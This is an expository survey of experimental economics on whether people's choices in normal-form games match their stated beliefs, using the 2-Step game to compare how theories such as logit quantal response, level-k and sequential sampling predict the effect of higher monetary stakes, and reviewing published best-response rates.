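# Monetary incentives and the match between stated beliefs and choices in normal-form games

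## Beliefs, choices and stakes in a normal-form game

A normal-form game, also called a strategic-form game, models a situation in which two or more people each pick an action without seeing what the others pick, and the combination of actions determines what everyone gets. Economists study these games in experiments, paying volunteers according to the outcome. In some experiments, each volunteer also reports how likely they think the opponent is to take each available action. These reported probabilities are the volunteer's *stated belief*.

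A researcher who has both a player's stated belief and their choice can check whether the two match. Much of economic theory assumes that people choose whatever pays best given what they expect others to do, so it is puzzling when a player states a belief and then picks an action that does worse under it. Such mismatches are common. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008), subjects played 14 two-person games with three actions per player, and on average they failed to choose the best action under their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games.

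People may not always act on their stated beliefs because too little money depends on the choice. Experimental games often pay around a dollar each, and the wrong action may cost a few cents. To test whether people would act on their beliefs more reliably with more money at stake, we need to define exactly what "the best action" means, what changes when the money goes up, and how often a player would choose the best action by luck.

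### The 2-Step game

All the examples use the 2-Step game. In *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour*, Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves (2020) built it for an experiment on how stakes affect play. Two players each choose one of four actions, a1 to a4. The table shows the points a player earns for each combination of actions.

| Own action | Opponent plays a1 | Opponent plays a2 | Opponent plays a3 | Opponent plays a4 |
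|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 40 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| a2 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| a3 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| a4 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

The game is symmetric, so the opponent faces the same table with the roles swapped. If one player chooses a1 and the other chooses a2, the first earns 70 points and the second earns 30.

In the standard definition, one action strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff against every possible choice by the other players (Bonanno, 2015, *Game Theory*). Against a1, a2, a3 and a4, action a2 gives 30, 40, 70 and 80 points, while a3 gives 20, 30, 40 and 70, so a2 dominates a3. Similarly, a3 dominates a4, so a2 also dominates a4. A player who wants as many points as possible has no reason to choose a3 or a4, and can see this without any belief about what the opponent will do.

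Choosing between a1 and a2 is harder. Against a1, a2 or a3, the action a1 pays more. Against a4 it pays 10 while a2 pays 80. Neither action dominates the other in the full table. But a4 is a dominated action for the opponent too, and a player who expects the opponent to avoid dominated actions can cross out the last two columns. What remains is a game with two actions each:

| Own action | Opponent plays a1 | Opponent plays a2 |
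|---|---|---|
| a1 | 40 | 70 |
| a2 | 30 | 40 |

Here a1 dominates a2, and two rounds of deleting dominated actions leave one action for each player. A game that can be reduced this way to one action per player is called *dominance-solvable*, which explains this game's name. Bonanno notes that the order of deletion does not affect the result when the dominance is strict.

A player only has to be rational to rule out a3 and a4 in the first round of deletion, but must also believe that the opponent is rational to settle on a1 in the second. A player who doubts the opponent's rationality may have good reason to choose a2.

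The *level-k* model is another way to describe such reasoning. It sorts players by how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player takes the action that does best against level 0, a level-2 player takes the action that does best against level 1, and so on. Against a level-0 opponent, who picks each action a quarter of the time, a1 earns 50 points on average, a2 earns 55, a3 earns 40 and a4 earns 25, so level 1 plays a2. The best action against a2 is a1, which earns 70 points, so level 2 plays a1. The best action against a1 is also a1, which earns 40 points, so all higher levels play a1 too. Only level-0 players therefore choose the two dominated actions, a3 and a4.

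### Beliefs and best responses

Suppose a player states that the opponent will take a1 with probability 30%, a2 with 35%, a3 with 20% and a4 with 15%. The *expected payoff* of an action is its average payoff under those probabilities, with each payoff weighted by the chance of getting it. For a1 the sum is

0.30 × 40 + 0.35 × 70 + 0.20 × 80 + 0.15 × 10 = 54.

The same sum gives an expected payoff of 49 for a2, 35 for a3 and 22 for a4. The *best response* to the belief is the action with the highest expected payoff, here a1. An action's *payoff gap* is the difference between its expected payoff and that of the best response. The gap is 5 points for a2 and 32 for a4.

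Now suppose the player has no idea what the opponent will do and states 25% for each action. The expected payoffs are then the ones that a level-1 player faces, and a2 is the best response with 55 points against 50. Neither belief is extreme, yet they point to different actions. Subtracting one row from the other shows where the switch happens. Write b2 and b4 for the stated probabilities of a2 and a4. The expected payoff of a1 exceeds that of a2 by

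10 + 20 × b2 − 80 × b4

points. If the player puts less than 12.5% on a4, then a1 is the best response whatever the rest of the belief looks like. Above 30%, a2 is. In between, the answer depends on how much weight falls on a2. A choice of a3 or a4 fits no belief at all.

An action is a *subjective best response* if it has the highest expected payoff given the player's own belief, and an *objective best response* if it has the highest expected payoff against the frequencies with which opponents actually played. An action can be either one without being the other. Suppose opponents play the four actions 30%, 35%, 20% and 15% of the time, and two players both state a uniform belief. The first chooses a2, which is a subjective best response to a mistaken belief and earns 5 points a round less on average than a1. The second chooses a1 and earns those 5 points, but the choice does not fit the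 stated belief. A rise in objective best responses may therefore come from better forecasts, with no improvement in how well people act on them. Because the question here is whether choices match stated beliefs, "best-response rate" will mean the share of choices that are subjective best responses.

This assumes that the points capture what the player cares about. Bonanno warns against assuming that players are selfish, and gives the example of a television contestant who may prefer sharing a jackpot to keeping all of it. If a player cares about what the opponent earns, the best action according to the payoff table may not be the best one for that player.

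### What the points are worth

In the experiment that used this game, each point added one percentage point to a participant's chance of winning a prize. Someone who ended with 70 points had a 70% chance of the prize and otherwise received $2.00. The prize was $2.50 for some participants and $22.00 for others, so winning paid $0.50 more than losing for the first group and $20 more for the second.

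Paying in chances looks roundabout, but it removes a nuisance. With sums of money, a cautious player might turn down the action with the higher average in favour of a safer one, and an observer could mistake the caution for an error. With only two possible outcomes there is no safer sum to prefer. Let p be the chance of winning and let u be the value that the player puts on an amount of money. The expected value of taking part is then

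u($2.00) + p × [u(prize) − u($2.00)].

The bracket is positive for anyone who prefers more money to less, so both the bold and the cautious player do best by making p as large as possible. They do this by choosing the action with the highest expected number of points.

It is now possible to put a price on each mistake under the first belief above.

| Action | Expected payoff | Payoff gap | Cost with $0.50 at stake | Cost with $20 at stake |
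|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 54 points | none | none | none |
| a2 | 49 points | 5 points | 2.5 cents | $1.00 |
| a3 | 35 points | 19 points | 9.5 cents | $3.80 |
| a4 | 22 points | 32 points | 16 cents | $6.40 |

Finding the best response by arithmetic takes sixteen multiplications. At the lower stake, a player who skips them and settles for a2 loses two and a half cents on average, which is hard to call a serious failure of reason. Losses are similarly small in other games. In *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games*, Levine and Fudenberg estimated how much players in several experiments lost by playing worse than they could have, and put the average at $0.03 to $0.64 per player where stakes ran from $2 to $30. They judged play against what players could have learned about their opponents, not against the beliefs players reported. Their figures therefore show that mistakes in game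 experiments tend to cost little, but do not measure the cost of ignoring one's own stated belief.

### Raising the stakes without changing the game

An experimenter can increase incentives in two different ways. They can multiply all of a player's payoffs by the same number greater than one, which raises the *incentive level*, or the stakes, or they can make one action more attractive relative to the rest, which changes *relative incentives*.

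Going from $0.50 to $20 multiplies every payoff by 40, so expected payoffs of 54, 49, 35 and 22 become 2,160, 1,960, 1,400 and 880. The gap between a1 and a2 grows from 5 to 200, but the order is the same and a1 is still the best response. In any game and for any belief, multiplying all expected payoffs by the same positive number preserves their order, as does adding the same amount to each. Bonanno proves for choices among lotteries in general that two sets of payoff numbers represent the same preferences whenever one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets* (2021) links this result to games, since with the opponents' behaviour held fixed, a player's payoffs have the same form as those of someone choosing among lotteries.

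A mistake costs participants only the money that depends on their choice, so generous pay can come with weak incentives. Adding a constant $10 to every outcome makes participants richer but leaves the gaps between payoffs unchanged. The $2.00 that players of the 2-Step game kept in any case is such a constant.

Changing a single cell of the table, by contrast, can change the best response. Suppose a1 paid 50 points against a4 instead of 10. Under a uniform belief, a1 would then earn 60 points on average and a2 would earn 55, so the best response would switch from a2 to a1. If more people chose a1 after this change, that would not be evidence that they had become better at acting on their beliefs, because the change would have given them a new reason to choose a1. According to Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves, a large literature shows that behaviour responds to relative incentives, but far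 less is known about the effect of the incentive level.

Scaling all payoffs by the same factor avoids this difficulty. For any given belief, the same action is the best response at $0.50 and at $20, and only the amount a player loses by choosing another action changes. But a player with more to win may think longer about the opponent and state a different belief, which may change the best response. If the best-response rate rises with the stakes, players may therefore be choosing more carefully under the same belief, or stating beliefs that better fit their choices. Telling these apart requires data on both choices and beliefs.

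### Reading a best-response rate against chance

A player who chooses at random among n actions, only one of which is the best response, has a one in n chance of choosing it. Random choice therefore produces a best-response rate of 50% with two options and 25% with four, and a high baseline leaves little room to detect differences. Partly for this reason, the experiment in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) used a task with four options. Published rates come from games with two, three and four actions, so comparing them directly can mislead.

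A simple correction puts the rates on a common scale. Imagine that a share s of choices are deliberate best responses and that the remainder are random clicks, of which one in n happens to be right. The observed rate is then s + (1 − s)/n, and solving for s gives

s = (rate − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n).

The corrected rate is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect consistency. A raw rate of 60% becomes 20% in a game with two actions, 40% with three and about 47% with four. The correction also enlarges differences, so in a four-action game a rise of 15 percentage points in the raw rate becomes a rise of 20 points in the corrected rate.

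One in n is the right baseline only for players who guess among all the actions, and few people are that careless. A player of the 2-Step game might notice that a3 and a4 are never worth choosing, then toss a coin between a1 and a2. Because the best response is always one of those two, this player chooses it half the time, whatever belief they have stated. The corrected rate would be 33%, even though the choice doesn't depend on the belief. In games with dominated actions, part of what looks like acting on beliefs may therefore be just avoiding those actions, and stakes could raise the best-response rate simply by making people more careful to avoid them.

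A best-response rate also counts small and large misses equally. Under the first belief above, the expected payoff is 5 points below the best response's for a2 and 32 points below for a4, but both count as failures. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) uses a graded measure, which rescales payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and then divides the chosen strategy's expected payoff by the best response's. In the 2-Step game, where payoffs run from 10 to 80, a2 scores 89%, a3 57% and a4 27% under that belief. Multiplying every payoff by 40 leaves these scores unchanged, so a difference in average scores between low and high stakes has to come from what players chose or what they believed.

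## What theories of play predict when every payoff is multiplied

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change the best response to any given belief, so higher stakes can affect play only by making players choose more carefully under the same belief or by changing the belief itself. Theories of play differ on whether either happens, and many allow neither.

### Theories in which the stakes make no difference

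In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's action is a best response to what the others actually do. Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, split this into two conditions, that players best-respond to their beliefs and that those beliefs are correct. Neither condition depends on the scale of the payoffs, so Nash equilibrium predicts that both players choose a1 in the 2-Step game whether the prize is worth $0.50 or $20.

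The level-k model assumes that players best respond to their beliefs, but not that those beliefs are correct. Level 1 chooses a2 and higher levels choose a1 at any stake. The model also takes the share of players at each level as given, so within it, raising the stakes cannot turn a level-1 player into a level-2 player.

In the closely related *cognitive hierarchy* model, players believe their opponents are a mix of all the levels below their own, so a level-2 player expects a mix of levels 0 and 1. Against this mix, a1 has a higher expected payoff than a2 if the weight on level 1 exceeds one seventh. That threshold depends only on the ratios of payoff differences, so the stakes again don't affect the prediction.

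In *random-belief equilibrium*, as Goeree and Louis describe it, each player draws a belief from a distribution around a central point and best-responds to it, and average choices match that central point. *Noisy-belief equilibrium* also gives players beliefs that are noisy but right on average. In the 2-Step game, a player whose draw puts little weight on a4 chooses a1, and one whose draw puts a lot of weight on it chooses a2, whatever the stakes. Both theories predict varied choices, but neither makes the draws less noisy when payoffs are larger.

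Multiplying every payoff also leaves predicted play unchanged if players learn from a fixed number of observations. In *sampling equilibrium*, which *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) sets out formally, each player observes k random draws of opponents' play, treats the sample frequencies as the true ones and best-responds to them. With k = 1, a player of the 2-Step game chooses a2 after seeing an opponent play a4 and a1 after seeing anything else. A larger prize doesn't change this, because k is fixed. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves note that regret minimisation and equilibrium under aversion to uncertainty also predict the same play at any scale.

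In theories that work through best responses to beliefs, everyone except level-0 players always best-responds. If players act on the beliefs they state, the best-response rate should therefore be 100% at both $0.50 and $20, which is a stronger prediction than that stakes have no effect. Best-response rates at ordinary stakes already count against these theories, unless people act on different beliefs from the ones they report.

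*M equilibrium*, which Goeree and Louis propose, is a harder case because it allows mistakes. It replaces both of Nash's conditions with weaker ones about rank. Players must choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, but by no specified amount. Their beliefs can be wrong, as long as they rank the actions in the same order as opponents' actual play would. Multiplying payoffs doesn't change any ranking, so the same choices and beliefs still count as an equilibrium, and in this sense the theory is scale-invariant.

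M equilibrium rules out much less than those theories do, however. Suppose that players of the 2-Step game choose the four actions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time at low stakes, and 90%, 7%, 2% and 1% at high stakes. Against either set of frequencies, a1 is the best action, followed by a2, a3 and a4. Players choose better actions more often in both cases, so both sets belong to the same M equilibrium. The theory therefore allows the best-response rate to more than double or to stay the same.

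### Logit choice: smaller mistakes are likelier

Theories of *quantal response* turn the loose idea that better actions are likelier into a formula. The most common version is the logit rule. If U(a) is the expected payoff of action a under the player's belief, the probability of choosing a is

p(a) = exp(λ × U(a)) / [the sum of exp(λ × U) over all available actions].

The parameter λ, or *payoff sensitivity*, measures how strongly choices respond to money. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows without limit the player's choices approach perfect best response. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, stress that the rule makes inconsequential errors more likely than costly ones. Only differences in payoff affect choices, so a constant such as the guaranteed $2.00 in the 2-Step experiment cancels out.

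The earlier belief of 30%, 35%, 20% and 15% gave expected payoffs of 54, 49, 35 and 22 points. These are worth 27, 24.5, 17.5 and 11 cents with $0.50 at stake, and $10.80, $9.80, $7.00 and $4.40 with $20 at stake. The value of λ used here, 2 per dollar, is purely illustrative.

| Action | λ × U with $0.50 at stake | Probability | λ × U with $20 at stake | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.54 | 28.5% | 21.6 | 88.0% |
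| a2 | 0.49 | 27.1% | 19.6 | 11.9% |
| a3 | 0.35 | 23.6% | 14.0 | 0.04% |
| a4 | 0.22 | 20.7% | 8.8 | under 0.001% |

The player's best-response rate rises from barely above chance to 88% even though the belief stays the same. The odds of choosing a1 over a2 are exp(λ × gap), so a gap of 2.5 cents gives odds of 1.05 to 1 and a gap of $1 gives 7.4 to 1. Larger mistakes disappear faster as the stakes rise. At the higher stake, the player almost never chooses a3 or a4 but still sometimes chooses a2, which is only 5 points worse than a1. If a belief leaves a1 and a2 just one point apart, the player picks the better of the two only about 60% of the time, even with $20 at stake.

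Other values of λ give very different results. With λ at 20 per dollar, the best-response rate rises from 56% to practically 100%. With λ at 0.02, it rises only from 25.0% to 26.4%. The logit rule predicts the direction of the change but not its size, unless other evidence determines λ. But if λ stays the same, anyone who best-responds moderately often at $0.50 should do so almost always at $20.

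### Where the errors come from

In one of the two standard interpretations of the logit rule, the player perceives each expected payoff with a random error and picks the action that looks best. If the errors are typically a few cents, they will often lead the player to pick the worse of two actions when the expected payoffs differ by 2.5 cents, but rarely when they differ by a dollar.

This only works if the errors do not grow with the payoffs. Under an older formula, the Luce ratio rule, the probability of choosing an action equals its share of the total expected payoff of all actions. Under the belief above, a1 accounts for 54 of 160 points, so the player chooses it 33.75% of the time. Multiplying every payoff by 40 does not change this share. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022) explain in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* that the Luce rule corresponds to errors that multiply payoffs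 instead of adding to them. For instance, someone who misjudges every payoff by ten per cent misjudges larger payoffs by larger amounts.

The Luce rule is sensitive to adding a constant to every payoff, though. If players count the guaranteed $2.00 as part of their payoff, raising the prize from $0.50 to $20 no longer multiplies every payoff by the same factor, and the probability of a1 rises from 25.8% to 32%. So even a scale-invariant rule can predict a modest effect in an experiment that raises the prize but not the guaranteed payment.

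Which kind of error is more plausible matters for the 2-Step game. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves showed participants the same table of points at both stakes. Someone whose sum is off by 6 points is therefore off by 3 cents at the lower stake and $1.20 at the higher one, so arithmetic errors grow in money terms with the prize. If these were the only errors, and players took no more care to avoid them at the higher stake, the best-response rate would not change.

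The second interpretation supplies the extra care. Here the player can choose any probabilities, but concentrating them on one action takes effort. The player picks the probabilities that maximise

[expected payoff] − (1/λ) × [the sum of p(a) × ln(4 × p(a)) over the four actions].

The second term penalizes precision. It is zero for someone who plays each action a quarter of the time, and it reaches its maximum of ln(4)/λ for someone who always plays the same action. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one action to another brings no net gain. This condition implies that p(a) is proportional to exp(λ × U(a)), which is the logit rule again.

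With λ at 2 per dollar, complete precision costs 69 cents. Choosing a1 for certain instead of at random gains only 7 cents at the lower stake, far less than that cost, but $2.80 at the higher stake. Even at the higher stake, the player chooses a1 only 88% of the time, because raising that to 100% would add 12 cents to the expected payoff and 18 cents to the cost. On this reading, a mismatch between beliefs and choices is a sensible way to save on the cost of precision, and higher stakes reduce mistakes. Friedman and Mauersberger point out that this cost function is a somewhat arbitrary choice. Other cost functions lead to other rules, and Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves show that many of these also shift choices towards better actions as stakes rise, provided that beliefs stay fixed.

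### When opponents' mistakes change too

So far the belief has stayed fixed. *Quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, adds the requirement that beliefs be correct. Players make mistakes according to a rule such as logit, and they know how often others make them and take this into account when they choose. In equilibrium, players who believe that others choose with certain frequencies will, under the rule, choose with those same frequencies themselves.

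When everyone's stakes rise, each player now makes fewer mistakes given a belief and also faces opponents who make fewer mistakes. Solving the 2-Step game with λ at 2 per dollar shows how different these two effects can be.

| Who has $20 at stake | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (everyone has $0.50) | 27.5% | 27.8% | 24.0% | 20.8% |
| One player, whose opponents have $0.50 | 39.3% | 60.5% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
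| Everybody | 98.4% | 1.6% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

When everyone has $0.50 at stake, opponents choose a4 about a fifth of the time, often enough to make a2 the best response by about one point. If only one player's stake rises to $20, that player mostly stops choosing a3 and a4 but still favours a2, because the opponents are as erratic as before. If everyone has $20 at stake, players almost never choose a4, so a1 becomes the best response by about 10 points and nearly everyone chooses it.

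The step from the first row to the second shows the effect of raising a player's own stakes while the belief stays fixed. The step from the second row to the third comes from a change in the belief. A researcher who raised everyone's stakes at once and recorded only choices would see a1 rise from 27.5% to 98.4%, and might wrongly attribute the whole rise to players taking more care with their own decisions.

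Goeree and Louis object to the equilibrium part of this theory, which requires all players to hold the same, exactly correct belief. Finding that belief means solving equations that have only approximate numerical solutions. They think it odd to assume that players who cannot reliably choose the better of two actions can do this, and they expect any data on beliefs to reject the equilibrium assumption. Their objection does not apply to the logit rule itself, so one can still test whether people act on stated beliefs more reliably at higher stakes by putting each player's own belief, right or wrong, into the rule and ignoring the equilibrium condition.

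### Reasoning further when it pays

In the logit rule, money affects how well players act on a belief but not how they form it. Alaoui and Penta (2014) do the reverse in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*. They keep the stepwise reasoning of the level-k model but let the number of steps depend on the stakes. They assume only that people reason as if they weighed the benefit of each further step against the mental effort it takes, not that people actually make this calculation.

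Reasoning starts from an *anchor*, the action a player would choose without strategic thought. After one step, the player realises that the opponent might play the anchor and considers the best response. After two steps, the player realises that the opponent might have reasoned this way too, and so on. In one example, two people each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. Naming exactly one less than the other person earns a bonus of at least 20 tokens, and a tie earns both people 10 extra. Someone who starts from 20 moves to 19, then to 18, and eventually to 11.

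Each step has a cost, which reflects the player's ability, and a value, which depends on the payoffs. The general theory does not specify how to calculate the value. One version, the *maximum-gain* rule, sets it to the most the player could gain by switching from their current action, across all the actions the opponent might take. For a player currently planning a2 in the 2-Step game, the gain is largest if the opponent plays a2. Switching to a1 then raises the payoff from 40 to 70, so the next step is worth 30 points. The player stops as soon as the next step's cost exceeds its value.

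Suppose the anchor is random play, the first step costs 20 cents, the second costs $1, and leaving the anchor is worth at most 30 points.

- With $0.50 at stake, 30 points are worth 15 cents. The player takes no step and chooses at random.
- With $20 at stake, 30 points are worth $6. The player takes both steps and understands why a1 might be the right choice.

The second player's choice depends on the opponent's stakes. If the opponent has $0.50 at stake, the player expects random choices and plays a2, the best response to them. If the opponent also has $20 at stake, the player expects a2 and responds with a1. A player with $0.50 at stake chooses at random against either opponent. Alaoui and Penta predict more generally that raising the opponent's stakes makes a player's behaviour more sophisticated, or at least no less so, unless the player has already reached the limit of their own reasoning.

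The players in this model have no trouble computing best responses. According to Alaoui and Penta, their limit is their ability to imagine the opponent going through the same steps. Once a player has taken a step, their choice always fits their belief. Higher stakes can therefore raise the best-response rate only by getting players to take a first step away from their anchor, because a player who moves from two steps to three was already consistent.

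Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves used a second game to test the maximum-gain rule. The 3-Step game differs from the 2-Step game only in that a player earns 10 points instead of 80 when playing a1 against a3 or a2 against a4. This makes a4 the only dominated action at the outset, and it takes three rounds of deletion to reach a1. But moving away from a4 gains at most 50 points and moving away from a3 at most 40, as in the 2-Step game. They therefore infer that if costs and anchors are the same, a3 and a4 should each be equally common in both games at any given stake.

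| Stakes of both players | a3, 2-Step | a3, 3-Step | a4, 2-Step | a4, 3-Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 8.8% | 30.2% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| $0.50 | 17.2% | 42.7% | 11.3% | 10.8% |

The prediction holds up well for a4 but fails badly for a3. How much this counts against the model depends on where players start, because more players may arrive at a3 in one game even if they have the same reason to leave it in both. Someone who starts from random play, or from a4, and takes one step arrives at a3 in the 3-Step game but at a2 in the 2-Step game. With those starting points, the model can accommodate the higher frequency of a3 observed in the 3-Step game. The data refute the claim of equal frequencies, but not the broader idea that people reason further when doing so is worthwhile. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves attribute the failure to the way the rule values a step, and suggest using the expected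 value of the information a player would gain.

### Gathering more evidence before choosing

In *Sequential Sampling Equilibrium* (Gonçalves, 2022), players start out unsure how often opponents take each action. Before choosing, they can draw observations of opponents' play one at a time. Each draw represents mental effort, such as recalling how people behaved in similar situations. After each draw, a player updates their belief and decides whether the value of another observation justifies the effort. When they stop, they best-respond to their current belief. In equilibrium, players sample from the action frequencies that their own choices generate.

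Suppose that a player of the 2-Step game starts by treating all mixtures of the four actions as equally likely. The average belief is then 25% on each action, and a2 is the best response by 5 points. A single draw raises the belief on the observed action to 40% and lowers the others to 20%. Only a draw of a2 changes the decision, making a1 better by 2 points. The player expects to draw a2 a quarter of the time, so one draw is worth half a point on average. Two draws together are worth 1.33 points, and even complete knowledge of opponents' frequencies would be worth only about 4.4 points.

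If each draw costs 3 cents, a player with $0.50 at stake draws nothing and chooses a2, because even complete knowledge is worth only 2.2 cents. With $20 at stake, one draw alone is worth 10 cents, so the player starts drawing. If none of five draws is a4, the probability the player assigns to a4 falls to one in nine. This is below the 12.5% threshold, so a1 is the best response whatever the other draws were.

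Fixed-sample theories predict no such effect, because the number of draws does not depend on payoffs. Gonçalves proves the general result that, as payoffs scale up, players end up choosing only actions that survive more and more rounds of reasoning about what rational opponents could do. As the cost of sampling vanishes, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The theory also predicts that players take longer to decide when payoffs are larger, and that their beliefs are random and lean towards their initial beliefs.

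In sequential sampling, as in Alaoui and Penta's model, players always best respond to the beliefs they reach. Without another source of error, the theory predicts that more money improves beliefs while the best-response rate stays at 100%. It also implies that nobody chooses a dominated action, yet some people do, even at the higher stake. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves added logit errors to the final choice when they simulated the theory for their two games. In this version, higher stakes lead players to gather more evidence and also make them less likely to err when acting on it.

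### The predictions side by side

The middle columns of the table below separate a player's own stakes from the opponent's. Raising a player's own stakes here leaves the opponent's actual behaviour unchanged, as in the second row of the equilibrium example above. The last column assumes that players report the belief they act on.

| Theory | Own stakes rise | Opponent's stakes rise | Best-response rate when own stakes rise |
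|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, level-k, cognitive hierarchy, random-belief, noisy-belief and fixed-sample equilibrium | No change | No change | No change |
| M equilibrium | Same sets of permitted choices and beliefs | Same sets | May change, but no prediction |
| Logit quantal response equilibrium | Fewer mistakes, same beliefs | Beliefs follow the opponent's new behaviour, and choices follow beliefs | Rises |
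| Endogenous depth of reasoning | More steps, which can change beliefs and choices | Player expects more steps from the opponent, up to own limit | Rises only if players leave their anchor |
| Sequential sampling equilibrium | More evidence, so beliefs and choices can change | Evidence reflects the opponent's new behaviour | No change, unless players also make errors in the final choice |

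## How often choices fit stated beliefs at ordinary stakes

In published experiments that record both choices and beliefs at a single level of pay, the share of choices that are best responses to stated beliefs ranges from 52% to 89%. These rates show how much room there is for higher stakes to improve the match. Part of the variation comes from the number of actions, and much of the rest from the games and the way experimenters ask about beliefs.

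### Half the choices in fourteen games

The lowest rate comes from the 14 three-action games in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, which subjects played once each. *Stated Second and First Order Beliefs and Decisions in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2001), an early report on the project, describes how subjects chose actions, stated what they expected opponents to do, and stated what they thought opponents expected of them. Different groups did these three tasks in different orders, because stating a belief might change how people then play. Stating beliefs mostly had no significant effect on subjects' actions.

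Wolff and Folli collected rates from several experiments and put the share of choices that were best responses to stated beliefs at 52%, and at 59% when subjects stated their beliefs first. Choosing at random among three actions would give 33%.

The mismatches were systematic, with subjects' stated beliefs showing deeper strategic thinking than their actions. In the 2004 version of the paper, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker suggest that people think harder about the opponent's payoffs when asked for a belief than when choosing an action. In the 2-Step game, for example, a player might choose a2, as if the opponent picked at random. When asked what the opponent will do, the same player would consider the opponent's payoffs, notice that the opponent's a3 and a4 are dominated, and put nearly all the probability on a1 and a2. The player's best response to that belief is a1.

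Small errors can produce mismatches, so a count of mismatches cannot show that people act on one belief and report another. Suppose a player of the 2-Step game thinks a2 has a 35% chance of being played and a4 a 20% chance, which makes a1 better than a2 by one point. If the player correctly chooses a1 but reports 22% for a4, taking the extra two percentage points from a1 or a3, the best response to the reported belief is a2, and the choice counts as a mismatch.

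Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker therefore estimated a statistical model that uses the actions and the reports together. In the model, subjects have an underlying belief in each task, which they respond to with some error when they choose and report with some error when asked. If subjects are consistent, the same underlying belief should account for both their actions and their reports, apart from the errors, but the test rejects this hypothesis.

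Some patterns are hard to explain as noise. For example, 70% of players might choose a2 while their reports cluster around a belief that gives a4 only a 5% chance. The best response to that belief is a1. Under the logit rule, errors can spread choices out, but the best response is always the most common choice, however low the payoff sensitivity.

If people don't think about the opponent until asked, more money might help by getting them to do so before they choose. But asking for beliefs first should have much the same effect, and 41% of choices still didn't fit the stated beliefs when subjects gave those beliefs before choosing. Failure to think about the opponent can therefore explain only part of the mismatch, unless stating a belief prompts much less thought than a large prize would.

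### Higher rates in constant-sum games

Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, found a closer match in ten one-shot games that also had three actions per player. Across all ten games, 67.2% of choices were best responses to stated beliefs. Wolff and Folli give the rates as 69% in constant-sum games and 65% in variable-sum games. In a constant-sum game, the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, so one player can gain only at the other's expense.

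An earlier version, *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, covers only constant-sum games and reports that choices fit stated beliefs 73% of the time. Eighty students at University College London, nearly all without training in game theory, played ten games that each divided £12 between two people. In every game they chose an action and predicted how many of the ten people in the other role would take each of the three available actions. The experimenter then drew one game at random and paid each student their earnings from it, which ranged from £1 to £11, plus up to £2 for an accurate forecast and a £5 fee. Forecasts paid less than choices so that cautious students would have little reason to use one as insurance against the other.

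Rey-Biel offers several reasons why these students did better than those of Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker:

- Some people will give up money to raise the total that both players receive, which looks like a mistake if one counts only their own payoff. The total is fixed in a constant-sum game, so this motive disappears. Making the opponent a pound richer also costs a full pound.
- The payoffs were small whole numbers of pounds, with no conversion from points into money. This makes expected payoffs easier to work out.
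- Students forecast how many out of ten people would choose each action. Rey-Biel expected them to find this more natural than giving probabilities for a single opponent's choice.

Some evidence from a different kind of game supports the argument about motives. Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, studied games in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or pass. In the standard version, both can earn more if they keep passing. Subjects maximised their earnings under their stated beliefs more often in a constant-sum version, which removes this opportunity.

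In Rey-Biel's data, however, the rate at which choices fit stated beliefs is only four percentage points higher in constant-sum games than in variable-sum games, and the variable-sum rate of 65% is still 13 points above Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's. Constant sums therefore seem to explain only a small part of the gap between the two studies. Most of it must come from differences in presentation, in the belief questions or in the particular games used.

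Constant-sum games can also produce matches by coincidence. In these games, the equilibrium action is also the safest, meaning that its worst possible payoff is the highest, so a player can find it without predicting what the opponent will do. If the safe action is also the best response to most stated beliefs, someone who always plays safe will appear to act on their beliefs. The students in the earlier version chose the equilibrium action 80% of the time but expected only 58% of their opponents to do the same. If anything, their actions look more sophisticated than their beliefs, which is the reverse of what Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found.

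Half of Rey-Biel's students stated a belief just before each choice, and the other half made all ten choices before learning they would be asked about beliefs. The order did not detectably affect their actions, but with ten to twenty people in each comparison, the tests could have missed a moderate effect.

### Games with two actions

The task is easier with only two actions to compare. In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) paired 28 students for 60 rounds of a game in which each player picked Green or Red. One player earned 6 points if both chose Green, 5 if both chose Red and 3 otherwise. The two players' points always summed to 8, and each point was worth five cents. Before every choice, students wrote down how likely they thought their opponent was to pick each colour, and could earn up to ten cents for accuracy.

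In this game, the best response changes when the chance of Green is 40%. A student who thinks both colours are equally likely loses only half a point, or 2.5 cents, by choosing wrongly. The largest loss is 15 cents, for a student who is certain that the opponent will pick Green.

Despite these tiny sums, 1,272 of the 1,680 choices, about 75%, were best responses to the stated belief. Nyarko and Schotter also tested whether students were instead responding to the opponent's record. They calculated the belief each student would have held by averaging the opponent's past choices, and found that only about 55% of choices were best responses to it, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. Students seem to have followed their own hunches, even though the average predicted opponents slightly better than their stated beliefs did.

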